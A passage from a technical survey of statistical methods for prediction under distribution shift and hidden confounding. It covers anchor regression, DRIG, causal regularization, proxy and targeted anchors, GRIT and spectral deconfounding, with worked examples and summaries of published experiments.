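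To address this, Londschien penalises the average squared mean residual in the worst fraction of environments instead of the average over all of them. If that fraction is a tenth, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shift. The weights in the example are then about 0.41 and 0.14. Compared with weights of 1/11, they reduce the risk from 3.68 to 3.45 in the common environments and from 2.74 to 2.45 in the rare ones. Londschien also tested the method on New York taxi fares, training on data from July 2019 and testing on data from April 2020, during the pandemic. Focusing the penalty on the worst pickup zones while lowering γ reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones and kept the average error similar. However, the method makes the estimates noisier, and it has no offsetting benefit when the shifts are normally distributed.

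### When the confounder shifts

The closed form moves towards the causal coefficients because it allows shifts only in the features. Theorem 1 also covers anchors that act on the outcome or on a hidden variable, and in those cases the best rule can move away from the causal coefficients.

In their second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden confounder. The direct effect of X on Y is again 1, and they assume the analyst knows this exactly. The causal coefficient still has a higher risk than adjustment, least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every shift size they plot, including zero. Adjustment and least squares are slightly better than anchor regression for small shifts, but anchor regression is best for medium and large ones, and its risk rises only slowly.

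A variant of the first example, made for this text, shows why. Let the anchor act on H, so that H = A + N_H, X = H + N_X and Y = X + 2H + N_Y. If H rises by 1, X rises by 1 and Y by 3, so a coefficient of 3 follows the change exactly, while the causal coefficient misses two thirds of it. The risk under a shift t in H is

(3 − b)²(t² + 1) + (1 − b)² + 1,

and the best coefficient for budget s is (3s + 4)/(s + 2). It starts at 2 and climbs towards 3, away from the causal value of 1. At a shift of 2 the causal coefficient has a risk of 21, compared with 5 for least squares and about 4.35 for γ = 5.

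The same thing happens in the illness example if hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, for reasons other than exposure, while the test works equally well everywhere. Anchor regression then gives the test a weight of (1 + s)/(2 + s), which rises towards 1 as the budget grows. The analyst need not decide beforehand whether the test or the exposure is safer, because the residuals of the training hospitals show it. But this works only if the next shift is of the same kind as those between the training hospitals.

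### Conditions on the guarantee

Theorem 1 covers shifts that add an amount to a variable. It does not bound the risk when a coefficient changes, for example when a laboratory changes its test so that each point of severity raises the reading by two points instead of one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also assume that the noise is independent of the anchors, but Londschien proves that it only needs to be uncorrelated with them, so some hospitals may have noisier data than others. The bound is then based on the average noise level in training, and the risk at a hospital with unusually noisy data can exceed that bound.

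The model must also be linear. Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose using the same penalty with nonlinear predictors but only conjecture that it gives similar protection. Other researchers have since adapted the method to outcomes that squared error does not suit, as in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, and to decision trees. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies the tree version to hospital data.

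When each environment has few cases, a large γ gives less protection than its value implies. Even if a hospital's true mean residual is zero, the observed mean is slightly off by chance, and the penalty applies to that error too. Londschien shows that when every environment has n cases, the effective value of γ never exceeds n. An analyst with ten patients per hospital who sets γ to 1,000 gets the protection of a γ of about 10.

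Rothenhäusler and colleagues tried the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They predicted rentals from temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the day as the anchor, and tested each rule on a held-out block of days. For days at the 90th percentile of error, the best γ was about 2 and lowered the error by about 10% compared with least squares. For the easiest days, the best γ was about 0.35. The pattern matches the theory, but the gain is modest. They also chose the best γ using the test days, which an analyst could not do in advance.

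The anchor has to come from outside the system. A patient's hospital ward would be a poor choice, because doctors send sicker patients to intensive care, so the ward is partly an effect of the illness. The analyst also has to have recorded the anchor or something close to it. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* covers the case where the data contain only noisy proxies for the anchor.

Anchor regression protects only against shifts in directions in which the anchors moved the variables during training. Suppose a single anchor always shifts a hidden variable by twice as much as a feature. Raising γ then protects against larger shifts in that two-to-one ratio, but not against a shift in the feature alone. More anchors would cover more directions, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues caution that including anchors for shifts that will not recur makes the predictions too conservative.

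A high γ can increase the risk if the next shift is in a different direction from those in training. In the first confounded example, only X moved in training. If H later shifts by t, the risk rises by (3 − b)²t², which is t² for adjustment, about 2.9t² for γ = 5 and 4t² for the causal coefficient.

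## Penalties for other kinds of bounded shift

Anchor regression estimates shifts from differences in average residuals, so it can miss shifts that leave averages unchanged, such as when two hospitals have the same average test readings but one laboratory is much less precise. It also requires a record of the source of those differences, which often doesn't exist. Several later methods keep the idea of a shift budget but estimate the shifts from other evidence.

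### Changes in variance

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method called DRIG, short for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. It uses the environment with the smallest shifts, such as a hospital with an unusually careful laboratory, as a reference. DRIG then picks the linear rule that minimises

(risk in the reference environment) + γ × (average excess risk over the reference).

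The average is over all environments, including the reference, whose excess is zero. The estimator is least squares on the reference environment alone at γ = 0 and on the pooled data at γ = 1.

The risk in an environment is the squared mean of the residuals plus their variance, so the excess rises if either one does. Anchor regression applies γ only to the squared means. A variant of the illness example, made for this text, shows what difference this makes. Suppose that two equally large hospitals both have a test that is correct on average, but at one of them the readings have extra noise of variance V. A rule with weight w on the test then has a mean residual of zero at both hospitals. The anchor penalty is zero for every rule, and whatever γ the analyst chooses, anchor regression gives the test the same weight as pooled least squares, 1/(2 + V/2). But the risk at the noisier hospital is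 higher by Vw², so the DRIG objective is

(1 − w)² + w² + γVw²/2,

and the best weight is 1/(2 + γV/2).

With V = 2 and γ = 5, the weight is 1/3 under anchor regression and 1/7 under DRIG. At a new hospital where the extra noise has variance 5, the DRIG rule has a risk of 0.86 and the anchor rule has a risk of 1.11, which is worse than discarding the test. At a hospital with no extra noise, the anchor rule does better, with a risk of 0.56 compared with 0.76 for DRIG.

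The general guarantee has the same form. For each environment e, let the matrix S_e hold the average squares and products of the noise terms, with S_0 for the reference. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG has the smallest worst-case risk over all target settings whose matrix is at most

S_0 + γ × average of (S_e − S_0).

("At most" means that no weighted combination of the noise terms has a larger average square.) For anchor regression the corresponding limit is

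average of S_e + (γ − 1) × average of μ_e μ_eᵀ,

where μ_e lists the means of the noise terms. Two environments supply only two such lists, so raising γ in anchor regression adds protection in at most two directions, however many features there are. DRIG adds it in every direction if the second environment shifts every variable. When the environments differ only in their means and the anchor is zero in the reference, the two methods coincide.

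The guarantee also covers shifts in the outcome and in hidden confounders, because the noise terms in this model can include them. In a simulation where every variable shifted, the error of the causal coefficients grew with the shift, and DRIG did clearly better than all the alternatives.

The main restriction is that the reference environment's shifts must be the smallest in every direction. If one hospital has imprecise blood tests and another has imprecise blood pressure readings, neither can be the reference. Shen and colleagues also prove a version that only requires the environments to divide into a mildly shifted group and a sufficiently more shifted one.

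Their main experiment used human cells in which biologists had altered one gene at a time, and the task was to predict the activity of one gene from nine others. The training data held 11,485 unaltered cells and ten environments, each with an alteration to one of the ten genes. For testing, Shen and colleagues took environments with an alteration to some other gene and kept the 50 on which least squares, fitted to the unaltered cells, did worst. The largest error across these 50 fell as γ rose and levelled off beyond a γ of about 5. It was lower for DRIG than for anchor regression or group DRO. Group DRO minimises the risk in the worst training environment, so it cannot protect against larger shifts. Choosing the environments where least squares did worst makes this a poor test of how much accuracy is lost through protection when shifts are mild, but it gives DRIG no obvious advantage over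 anchor regression.

DRIG also improved on pooled least squares in predicting the heart rates of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, after training on 784 patients from other hospitals in four regions of the United States. Anchor regression and group DRO did not. This evidence is weaker because the test set had only 67 patients and no region met the reference condition.

### Differences in risk between two datasets

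In *Causal Regularization*, Lucas Kania and Ernst Wit arrive at nearly the same penalty by another route. Their analyst has one dataset from normal conditions and one from shifted conditions, and no record of what caused the shift. The shift may change the features but never the outcome directly. The estimator minimises

½ × (normal risk + shifted risk) + (λ/2) × (shifted risk − normal risk).

Collecting terms gives the normal risk plus (1 + λ)/2 times the difference, which is the DRIG objective for two equally weighted environments with γ = 1 + λ.

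As in anchor regression, a shift adds to the risk in proportion to its square, so the difference between the two risks is the cost of a shift of the size seen in training. If the next shift's average square can be up to m times as large in every direction, the worst-case risk is exactly

normal risk + m × (shifted risk − normal risk).

For example, a rule with risks of 3 and 5 in the two datasets has a worst case of 13 at m = 5. A rule with risks of 6 and 6.5 has higher risks in both datasets, but its worst case at m = 5 is 8.5. To minimise the worst case for a given m, the analyst sets λ = 2m − 1, so λ = 9 covers five times the squared shift.

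With finite data the analyst can only estimate these risks. For normally distributed variables with mean zero, Kania and Wit prove that the true worst-case risk exceeds the estimated one by no more than a certain margin, with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−q). When both datasets have n cases and n is large, the margin is roughly proportional to

m × (‖β‖₁² + 1) × √((4q + 8 log p)/n),

where p is the number of features, ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and q sets the confidence level. The margin grows in proportion to m but shrinks only with the square root of n. An analyst who wants to cover twice the squared shift with the same margin therefore needs about four times as much data. Extra features cost little by themselves, because p enters through its logarithm, but large coefficients are expensive.

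An analyst who does not know m could choose λ by cross-validation. Kania and Wit study a procedure that fits the rule with several values of λ on part of the data and keeps the value with the smallest absolute difference in risk on the rest. They prove that, as the datasets grow, this choice does as well as one made knowing the true distributions. But the result does not help in choosing a bounded budget, because it measures performance only by the risk difference. That is the right standard for arbitrarily strong shifts, where the risk difference dominates everything else.

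In large samples the procedure leads to full invariance. When the shifts reach every feature, the estimate approaches the causal Dantzig as λ grows. This earlier estimator makes the covariance between features and residuals the same in both datasets. With one feature, it equals the change in the average of XY divided by the change in the average of X². In the confounded example from the previous section, the causal coefficient is 1. If the shift is zero in the normal data and has an average square of 3 in the other dataset, the average of X² rises from 2 to 5 and the average of XY from 4 to 7. The estimate is then 3/3 = 1, because the confounder contributes equally to both datasets and cancels.

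In small samples such a ratio is erratic, and a moderate λ can give much better predictions even under very strong shifts. Kania and Wit found this in simulations with 250 and 1,000 cases per dataset and squared shifts 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger than in training. Cross-validation then selects a moderate λ because of estimation error, regardless of how large the next shift will be.

Their two applications again compare causal regularization with the causal Dantzig. One predicts the quantity of fish sold at New York's Fulton market from its price, with stormy days as the shifted dataset and Wednesdays held out for testing. The other predicts the activity of a yeast gene from ten other genes. Causal regularization had a lower error in all 1,000 resamples of the Wednesdays and in all 25 splits of the yeast data. The resamples reuse the same few Wednesdays, so they amount to one comparison.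 Beating the causal Dantzig also doesn't show that causal regularization beats least squares.

### Noisy records and expected directions

Sometimes the analyst knows what varies between environments but can measure it only roughly. For example, a hospital may have patients' postcodes but not their incomes. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Michael Oberst and colleagues work out what happens when such a proxy replaces the anchor.

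If an anchor has variance 1 and a rule's residual rises by b for each unit of the anchor, the part of the residual that the anchor explains has an average square of b². For a proxy equal to the anchor plus independent noise, that average is only ρb², where ρ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. Anchor regression protects against squared shifts of up to γ times the training average, but using the proxy makes the penalty too small and lowers this limit to 1 + (γ − 1)ρ times. With γ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the limit falls from 5 to 3.

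Since ρb² is zero exactly when b² is, an analyst who wants full invariance can use a noisy proxy. The noise does harm only when the shift budget is finite. Raising γ could compensate, but Oberst and colleagues show that ρ generally cannot be determined from the data. With several anchors, the proxies may also be noisier in some directions than in others, and a γ large enough for the noisiest direction gives too much protection in the rest. In one of their simulations, the anchor that moved the effects of the outcome had a noisier proxy than the anchor that moved its causes. The effects therefore looked more stable than they were, and the rule relied on them too heavily.

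A second proxy solves the problem if its noise is independent of the first one's. The penalty becomes

cov(residual, W) × cov(residual, Z) / cov(W, Z),

where W and Z are the proxies. Noise that affects only one proxy adds nothing to any of these covariances. If both proxies equal the anchor plus noise, the penalty is b × b / 1 = b², as if the analyst had recorded the anchor itself, and the full guarantee returns. Both proxies must respond to everything that varies. If one reflects income and the other reflects smoking, neither reveals how noisy the other is.

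Oberst and colleagues also let the analyst specify where the next shift will probably go. Anchor regression treats a rise and a fall of the same size as equally likely, so its set of allowed shifts centres on the training average. Their targeted version takes an expected mean and covariance for the anchor and centres the set on that forecast. Suppose, in the illness example, that the new laboratory is known to read about 2 points too high, with a variance of 1. The targeted rule gives the test a weight of 1/3 and subtracts the expected error. Its risk is 0.67 if the forecast is right, compared with 0.86 for a centred rule with a budget large enough to cover the same shift. If the laboratory turns out to have no error, the correction raises the targeted rule's risk to 1.00, no better than discarding the test, while the centred rule's risk is 0.76. In their simulation, too, the targeted rule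 did best when the expected shift occurred and worse than the others when it did not.

Oberst and colleagues tested these methods on air pollution in five Chinese cities, training on three seasons and predicting the fourth, with temperature as the proxy. In 11 of the 20 combinations of city and season, cross-validation chose no extra protection, which reduces the method to ordinary least squares. In the other nine, the proxy method lowered the average error from 0.537 to 0.531, and the targeted version, which was given the mean and variance of temperature in the held-out season, lowered it to 0.525. These gains are only about 1% and 2%, but the targeted version was never worse than least squares by more than 0.001. When they replaced temperature with artificially noisy copies, using two copies instead of one did not change the proxy method's average error and lowered the targeted version's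 from 0.529 to 0.526. Only a tenth of each copy's variance was noise, so a second copy had little to correct.

### Other kinds of outcome

Squared error does not suit an outcome such as a grade of illness, or a survival time when some patients are still alive at the end of the study. In *Distributional Anchor Regression*, Lucas Kook, Beate Sick and Peter Bühlmann predict the whole distribution of the outcome instead of its average. They replace squared error with the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened, and the ordinary residual with a score residual, which measures how much the fit to one case would change if the prediction shifted slightly. In a survival model, the score residual is the number of events observed for a patient (0 or 1) minus the number the model expected by the end of that patient's follow-up. They penalize the part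 of the score residuals that the anchors explain.

The guarantee is weaker than in the linear case. If the mean score residual depends linearly on the anchors, it becomes the same under every intervention on them as the penalty grows, but the rest of the residuals' distribution may still change. The penalised loss also does not equal a worst-case risk over a stated set of shifts, so the penalty strength, ξ, does not correspond to an exact bound on the size of the shift.

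The method was tested on house prices in 506 Boston census tracts, with each town predicted from the other 91. Predictions improved in the hardest areas, such as Beacon Hill and Back Bay, and got worse in most of the others. A mild penalty achieved a notable part of the improvement with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

*Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation* (Durand, Varando and colleagues, 2024) extends the linear guarantee to several outcomes and applies it to climate science. If the anchor's shifts stay within γ times their training size, the covariance matrix of all features and outcomes can exceed the training matrix by at most γ − 1 times the part that the anchor explains. An analyst can therefore add the anchor penalty to any method whose loss is a linear function of the covariances. Durand and colleagues do so for multiple regression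 with several outcomes, reduced-rank regression (which predicts all the outcomes from a few combinations of features) and partial least squares.

### Learning directions without outcome labels

All the penalties so far use residuals or risks, so they need known outcomes from different environments. Two recent proposals get the directions of shift from data without outcomes.

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses matched pairs, such as the same bird photographed against land and against water. A fixed pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers. The analyst subtracts one list from the other in every pair, finds the r directions in which these differences are largest overall, and removes those directions from the data before fitting a classifier.

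Their bound on the risk in the target setting has three parts: the risk in training, the effect of any change in how common different values of the stable features are, and the product

ρ × ‖w_U‖.

Here ρ is the size of the shift in the unstable directions, and ‖w_U‖ is the total weight that the classifier puts on them. The bound contains their product because a shift changes the classifier's score by at most ρ‖w_U‖, and the logistic loss changes by no more than the score does. Someone who deploys the classifier usually cannot control ρ, but matched pairs can reduce ‖w_U‖ without a forecast of ρ. If ρ is 4, cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers this part of the bound from 2 to 0.4.

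GRIT therefore needs no shift budget, but it enforces full invariance along the directions it learns from pairs, discarding them even if the next shift is tiny. The partial alternative is a consistency penalty, which adds λ times the average squared difference between the classifier's scores within pairs. Bai and colleagues also bound the risk of this method. In their bound, the λ that minimises the two main competing terms is proportional to ρ, so the analyst again has to estimate the size of the shift.

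Real pairs are noisy because the two photographs in a pair differ in more than background. This noise causes error in GRIT's directions, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs and is worst when some unstable direction varies little within the pairs. If r is too low, an unstable direction remains and a classifier that uses it can still perform arbitrarily badly, while setting r too high discards useful information.

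Bai and colleagues tested GRIT on coloured digits, where colour predicted the label in training but was misleading in testing. Accuracy was 17% with ordinary training, 57% with the consistency penalty and 68% with GRIT. On birds with misleading backgrounds, the same three methods had worst-group accuracies of 53%, 67% and 70%. Across these two datasets and eight training objectives, GRIT beat the consistency penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. These tests measure accuracy where the unstable cue is misleading, so they favour removing the cue completely and do not show how much accuracy this loses under a small shift.

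The choice of pairs mattered as much as the method. In a dataset of cars where both the background and a nearby object were misleading, 256 pairs that varied only the background gave a worst-group accuracy of 56.7%, and 256 that varied only the object gave 43.8%. An even mix of the two kinds, with the same total number of pairs, gave 71.9%.

Unlabelled data from different environments can replace the pairs when the outcome causes the features, as an illness causes symptoms. Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, assume that environments, such as hospitals, shift only the features. Any difference in average features between hospitals then comes from the shifts and carries no information about the outcome, so the analyst can measure it without knowing the patients' outcomes. The method minimises squared error on the labelled cases plus γ times a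 penalty on weights in the directions in which the hospitals' average features differ.

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this rule has the smallest worst-case risk over shifts that exceed the average squared shift in the labelled environments by up to γ times the variance of those averages. A second version penalises the directions in which the features' variances differ. Its penalty uses squared differences between variances, so γ depends on the units of measurement and is not a simple multiple of the training shifts.

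The assumption about the outcome is strong. If some hospitals have sicker patients, their average readings differ because of the illness, and the penalty discards a useful signal. Because anchor regression uses the outcomes, it would increase the weight on the test in that case.

In one experiment, Saengkyongam and colleagues used the arterial pressure of 128 patients to predict changes in the volume of blood that the heart pumps per beat, treating each patient as an environment. They first subtracted each patient's averages, because differences in patients' baseline volumes would have broken the assumption. The variance version had a lower average error than a standard penalised regression on pooled data, most clearly when only 20 patients had labels. The rank correlation between predicted and true changes was about 0.8 for both methods. Shrinking every prediction by the same factor does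 not change the rank correlation, so some of the gain may come simply from smaller predictions. Tuning γ on the test patients worked much better than choosing it by cross-validation, and Saengkyongam and colleagues call the choice of γ an open problem.

The table lists what each method needs and what its parameter means.

| Method | Input | Shifts covered | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIG | Labelled environments, one with the smallest shifts | Changes in the mean and variance of any variable's noise | γ: multiple of the average excess over the reference |
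| Causal regularization | One normal and one shifted labelled dataset | Changes in the mean and variance of features, not of the outcome | λ: covers (1 + λ)/2 times the squared training shift |
| Anchor regression with one proxy | Labelled data and a noisy proxy for the anchor | Shifts in the anchor, up to a smaller and usually unknown size | γ: covers 1 + (γ − 1)ρ times the squared training shift |
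| Anchor regression with two proxies | Two proxies with independent noise | Same as with a recorded anchor | γ: covers γ times the squared training shift |
| Targeted anchor regression | A recorded anchor or two proxies, and a forecast | Shifts around the forecast | Expected mean and covariance of the anchor |
| Distributional anchor regression | A recorded anchor; ordered or censored outcomes allowed | No stated set; stabilises the mean score residual | ξ: strength of the penalty |
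| Anchor penalty for several outcomes | A recorded anchor and several outcomes | Shifts in the anchor | γ: covers γ times the squared training shift |
| GRIT | Labelled data, matched pairs and fixed features | Shifts of any size in the removed directions | r: number of directions removed |
| Unlabelled environments, means | A few labelled and many unlabelled environments; the outcome causes the features | Added shifts where environment averages differ | γ: extra squared shift, as a multiple of the variance of the averages |
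| Unlabelled environments, variances | Same | Added shifts where feature variances differ | γ: strength of the penalty, dependent on units |

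## Ridge and similar penalties when confounders are hidden

The methods described so far compare environments or matched pairs to learn what shifts. Many analysts have only one dataset, collected under one set of conditions. A hidden confounder can still distort their coefficients, and several researchers have tried to reduce this distortion with penalties that statisticians devised to prevent overfitting.

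A rule fitted to few cases picks up chance patterns, which often show up as large coefficients. Ridge regression therefore minimises

(average squared error) + λ × (sum of squared coefficients),

and the lasso uses the sum of absolute coefficients instead. Both pull coefficients towards zero, and the lasso sets some of them to exactly zero. Chance patterns fade as a dataset grows, so someone who only wants to predict similar cases needs less and less penalty. Dominik Janzing argues in a 2019 paper, which has the same title as Kania and Wit's, *Causal Regularization*, that someone who wants the causal coefficients may need the penalty even with unlimited data.

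### Confounding that resembles a small sample

Write the outcome as a·X + E, where a lists the causal coefficients and E is everything else that affects the outcome. Least squares returns

a + Σ⁻¹c,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and c lists their covariances with E. In a small sample without confounding, c differs from zero by chance. With a hidden confounder it differs from zero however many cases the analyst collects.

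In Janzing's model, these two errors have the same distribution. Every feature is a random mixture of independent hidden sources, and E is another random mixture of the same sources. The covariance between a feature and E is therefore the sum, over all sources, of the source's weight in the feature times its weight in E. The chance covariance in a small sample is the sum, over all cases, of the feature's value times the noise. If the weights are as random as the values, the two sums behave alike. Confounding by 50 hidden sources then distorts the coefficients just as a sample of 50 cases would, even if the analyst has a million cases. Ridge and the lasso reduce the error whatever its origin, so they should help against both.

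To see how much penalty this calls for, consider that correlated features vary more in some directions than in others. Height and weight vary a lot along the line on which both rise, and little along the line on which one rises while the other falls. Where the variance is v, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by v/(v + λ). In the random-mixing model, the causal coefficient has the same prior variance σ_a² in every direction, while the confounding error has variance σ_c²/v, because least squares divides by the features' variance. The share of the least-squares coefficient to credit to the causal effect is then

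σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_c²/v) = v / (v + σ_c²/σ_a²).

This is ridge regression with λ = σ_c²/σ_a², the expected strength of confounding relative to the causal effects. If λ is 1, ridge multiplies the coefficient by 4/5 in a direction with variance 4 and by 1/5 in a direction with variance 1/4.

Cross-validation is the usual way to choose λ, but the held-out cases have the same confounding as the training data, so using it improves the predictions. With plenty of data, cross-validation therefore selects almost no penalty. Janzing notes that the analyst would need datasets with different confounding, that is, several environments, for cross-validation to work.

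### Estimating the strength of confounding

Janzing and Schölkopf (2018), in *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*, estimate the missing quantity, confounding strength, from the coefficients. They define it as the squared length of the confounding error divided by the sum of the squared lengths of that error and the causal vector. It ranges from 0, when there is no confounding, to 1, when the features have no effect.

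Under the random-mixing model, the squared least-squares coefficient in a direction with variance v averages σ_a² + σ_c²/v. This average is the same in every direction unless there is confounding, which concentrates the coefficients in the low-variance directions. Janzing estimates the ratio σ_c²/σ_a² from the degree of concentration. The method needs many features because any single coefficient could be large by chance. Janzing uses the estimated strength of confounding to estimate the length of the causal vector, and increases λ until the ridge or lasso coefficients have that length.

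He tested this on simulated data with 30 features and 1,000 cases. A run counted as a success if its error was clearly lower than the errors from both least squares and setting every coefficient to zero, and as a failure if it was clearly higher than either. Ridge with the estimated penalty succeeded in 69% of runs and failed in 8%, whereas cross-validated ridge succeeded in 8% and failed in 56%. The lasso succeeded in 55% of runs with the estimated penalty and 15% with cross-validation. With only 50 cases and no confounding, the two versions of ridge had similar success rates (63% and 65%). He drew the mixing weights at random, so the simulations show that the method works when its main assumption holds.

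Real data with known confounding are rare, so Janzing and Schölkopf built an optical device in which a webcam feeds a nine-pixel image to a screen and a sensor measures the screen's brightness. A randomly varying voltage acts as a confounder by driving two lights, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor. Their estimates of confounding strength rose with the true strength but tended to be too low. For a purely confounded dataset, the estimate was 0.77 instead of 1. Choosing the penalty from such estimates clearly improved the coefficients in three of the nine datasets that left room for improvement, and never made them worse.

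Another test used ratings of red wine and 11 measured ingredients, of which alcohol matters most. Dropping alcohol turns it into a hidden confounder, because it correlates with the other ingredients. Measured against the coefficients from the full regression, those from cross-validated regression without alcohol had a relative squared error of about 0.8. With the estimated penalty, the error fell to 0.45 for ridge and 0.35 for the lasso. This is a large gain, but it depends on the full regression being nearly free of confounding, which nobody has verified.

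The estimate also needs a lot of data, because overfitting produces the same concentration in low-variance directions. In simulations with ten features and no confounding, the associated test still gave too many false positives with 1,000 cases and worked roughly as intended only with 10,000. Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength*, prove that the estimate generally converges to a wrong value when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases. With half as many features as cases, the average of 1/v, which is used in the estimate, comes out at twice its true value. They derive a corrected version, but no version works if the features vary equally in all directions, because there are then no low-variance directions.

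This makes the choice of units awkward. Features in different units have no natural common scale, so analysts usually rescale each to variance 1. But if the features are uncorrelated, rescaling gives every direction the same variance, which removes the information the method needs. Ridge itself also depends on the units, because recording a length in metres instead of centimetres makes its coefficient a hundred times larger and the penalty on it ten thousand times larger.

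Janzing also proves a bound for rules that need not be linear. It assumes that the hidden sources influence the outcome linearly, with weights that point in a random direction. With high probability, the risk when someone sets the features by intervention then exceeds the ordinary risk by at most a margin proportional to

b × √(V(k + 1)/ℓ).

Here ℓ is the number of sources, V is the variance of their contribution to the outcome, and b is the limit on how far the candidate rules can be from the best prediction of the unconfounded part of the outcome. k is the number of independent ways in which those rules can correlate with the sources. When k is small and ℓ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to all the directions in which the rules can correlate with the sources, so fitting the rules to confounded data does little harm. With k = 9 and ℓ = 1,000, the square root is 0.1 times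 the standard deviation of the sources' contribution. Nobody observes ℓ, k or b, and Janzing expects the bound to be useful more for qualitative insight than for usable numbers.

### When shrinkage helps and when it hurts

Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, work out when causal estimation needs more penalty than prediction. They study ridge with features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and measure the risk when someone sets the features without regard to the confounder. Let g be the confounding error, so that least squares converges to a + g. The answer depends on

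ζ = g·(a + g) / ‖a + g‖².

With unlimited data and features of variance 1, ridge divides the least-squares vector by 1 + λ. Multiplying that vector by 1 − ζ brings it as close as possible to the causal vector a, so the best causal penalty is λ = ζ/(1 − ζ) when ζ is between 0 and 1. Prediction needs no penalty when data are unlimited. Vankadara and colleagues prove that with limited data, too, the best causal penalty exceeds the best predictive one whenever ζ is positive. If ζ is 1 or more, the causal vector makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the least-squares vector, and the best ridge rule sets every coefficient to zero. If ζ is negative, causal estimation needs less penalty than prediction, and the best causal λ can be negative, which makes the coefficients larger.

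In Janzing's model, ζ lies between 0 and 1 because two random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Adding a perpendicular error g to the causal vector a always makes it longer, so shortening the result brings it closer to a. If a and g have equal length, ζ is 1/2, and halving the coefficients halves the squared error. Ridge cannot reduce the error further, because with equal variances it shortens the vector without changing its direction.

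With one feature there is no perpendicular direction, and the sign of the confounding determines whether ridge initially moves the coefficient toward or away from its causal value. In the example used for anchor regression, X = A + H + N_X and Y = X + 2H + N_Y, the feature has variance 3 and covariance 5 with the outcome. Ridge gives 5/(3 + λ), which starts at the least-squares value of 5/3 and reaches the causal value of 1 at λ = 2. If the confounder instead lowers the outcome, so that Y = X − 2H + N_Y, ridge gives 1/(3 + λ), which starts at 1/3 and moves away from 1 as λ grows. We cannot tell from measurements of X and Y alone whether the causal coefficient is larger or smaller than the least-squares one.

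Such cases could arise in medicine. A drug that saves lives but goes mainly to the sickest patients looks less useful than it is. If the estimate still shows a benefit, ridge makes that benefit look even smaller.

Shrinkage can also reintroduce confounding that the analyst had removed. Suppose H is recorded and included as a control. In the original example, the correct coefficients are 2 for H and 1 for X. If a penalty on H alone halves its coefficient, the best coefficient for X rises to 4/3, because X picks up part of H's effect. *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference* (2025) attributes this regularization-induced confounding to an accidental assumption that there is little or no selection bias. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) points out the danger for controls that strongly predict who gets a treatment but are only weakly associated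 with the outcome, since aggressive shrinkage weakens them even when the model is correct.

### Confounders that affect many features

A few strong confounders can produce a different pattern of error from Janzing's many random sources. If one confounder raises hundreds of gene readings together, the features vary a lot in one direction as a result, and the confounding error lies mostly in that direction.

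If each of p features equals H plus independent noise of variance 1, and H also adds 2H to the outcome, the error in each coefficient is 2/(p + 1), or 0.02 with 99 features. Bühlmann and Ćevid call this decrease with p a blessing of dimensionality. But together the 99 errors still reproduce 99% of the variance that the confounder adds to the outcome. They lie along a direction in which the features have variance 100, compared with 1 in every orthogonal direction. Ridge with λ = 1 keeps 99% of the coefficient in the confounded direction and halves the coefficients in the others, which is nearly the opposite of what the analyst wants.

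Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, shrink the high-variance directions instead. Their trim transform works as follows:

1. Split the feature data into its principal directions and compute the size of the data in each (the singular values).
2. Reduce every size above the median to the median.
3. Apply the same transformation to the outcome, then run the lasso.

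The method assumes that only a few features have causal effects, while the confounding spreads thinly over many. The transformation leaves the confounding too weak for the lasso to select but preserves most of the signal from the causal features. An older method called Lava has nearly the same effect. It splits each coefficient into two parts, with a lasso penalty on one and a ridge penalty on the other. The ridge part absorbs the confounding, so the analyst discards it and keeps only the lasso part as the estimate of the causal coefficient.

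Ćevid and colleagues prove that, with more features than cases, the method's error shrinks as fast as the lasso's would without confounding, provided each confounder affects many features. If a confounder affects only one, the method cannot separate its influence from a causal effect. In their simulations with 200 cases and 600 features, the trim transform greatly reduced the error when there was confounding and barely increased it when there was none. *Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models* (2023) reports a later simulation with nonlinear effects, in which deconfounding did slightly worse when the confounders affected no features but helped even when they affected only a small proportion.

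They also tried the method on the activity of 14,713 genes in 491 muscle samples, using 65 recorded variables as proxies for likely confounders. They selected predictive genes twice, once from the raw data and once after removing the influence of some or all of the 65 variables. Averaged over 500 target genes, the two selections were more similar when made with the trim transform or Lava than with the plain lasso. Greater similarity means that the confounders influenced the selection less, but it doesn't show that the selected genes are causes.

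A dominant direction need not come from a confounder. *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (2025) warns that if the features have shared factors of their own, the method has difficulty separating these from confounding. *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (Raykov, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving out or shrinking effects along the directions that shared factors explain, and stresses that having many features does not identify causal effects without further assumptions.

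The penalty remains essential when the rule is more flexible. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist, 2026) adapts the idea to boosting, which builds a predictor by adding many small decision trees one at a time. Its modified loss slows learning in the high-variance directions, but a learner that runs long enough still fits the confounding. The analyst therefore has to stop it after it has learned the signal but before it fits the confounding.

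### Ridge as protection against measurement error

Ridge also has a robustness guarantee that needs no assumptions about confounders. Suppose the training features are accurate, but in the target setting each reading contains an independent error U with mean 0 and variance λ, as when a hospital switches to cheaper instruments. The rule then predicts b·(X + U), and its risk is

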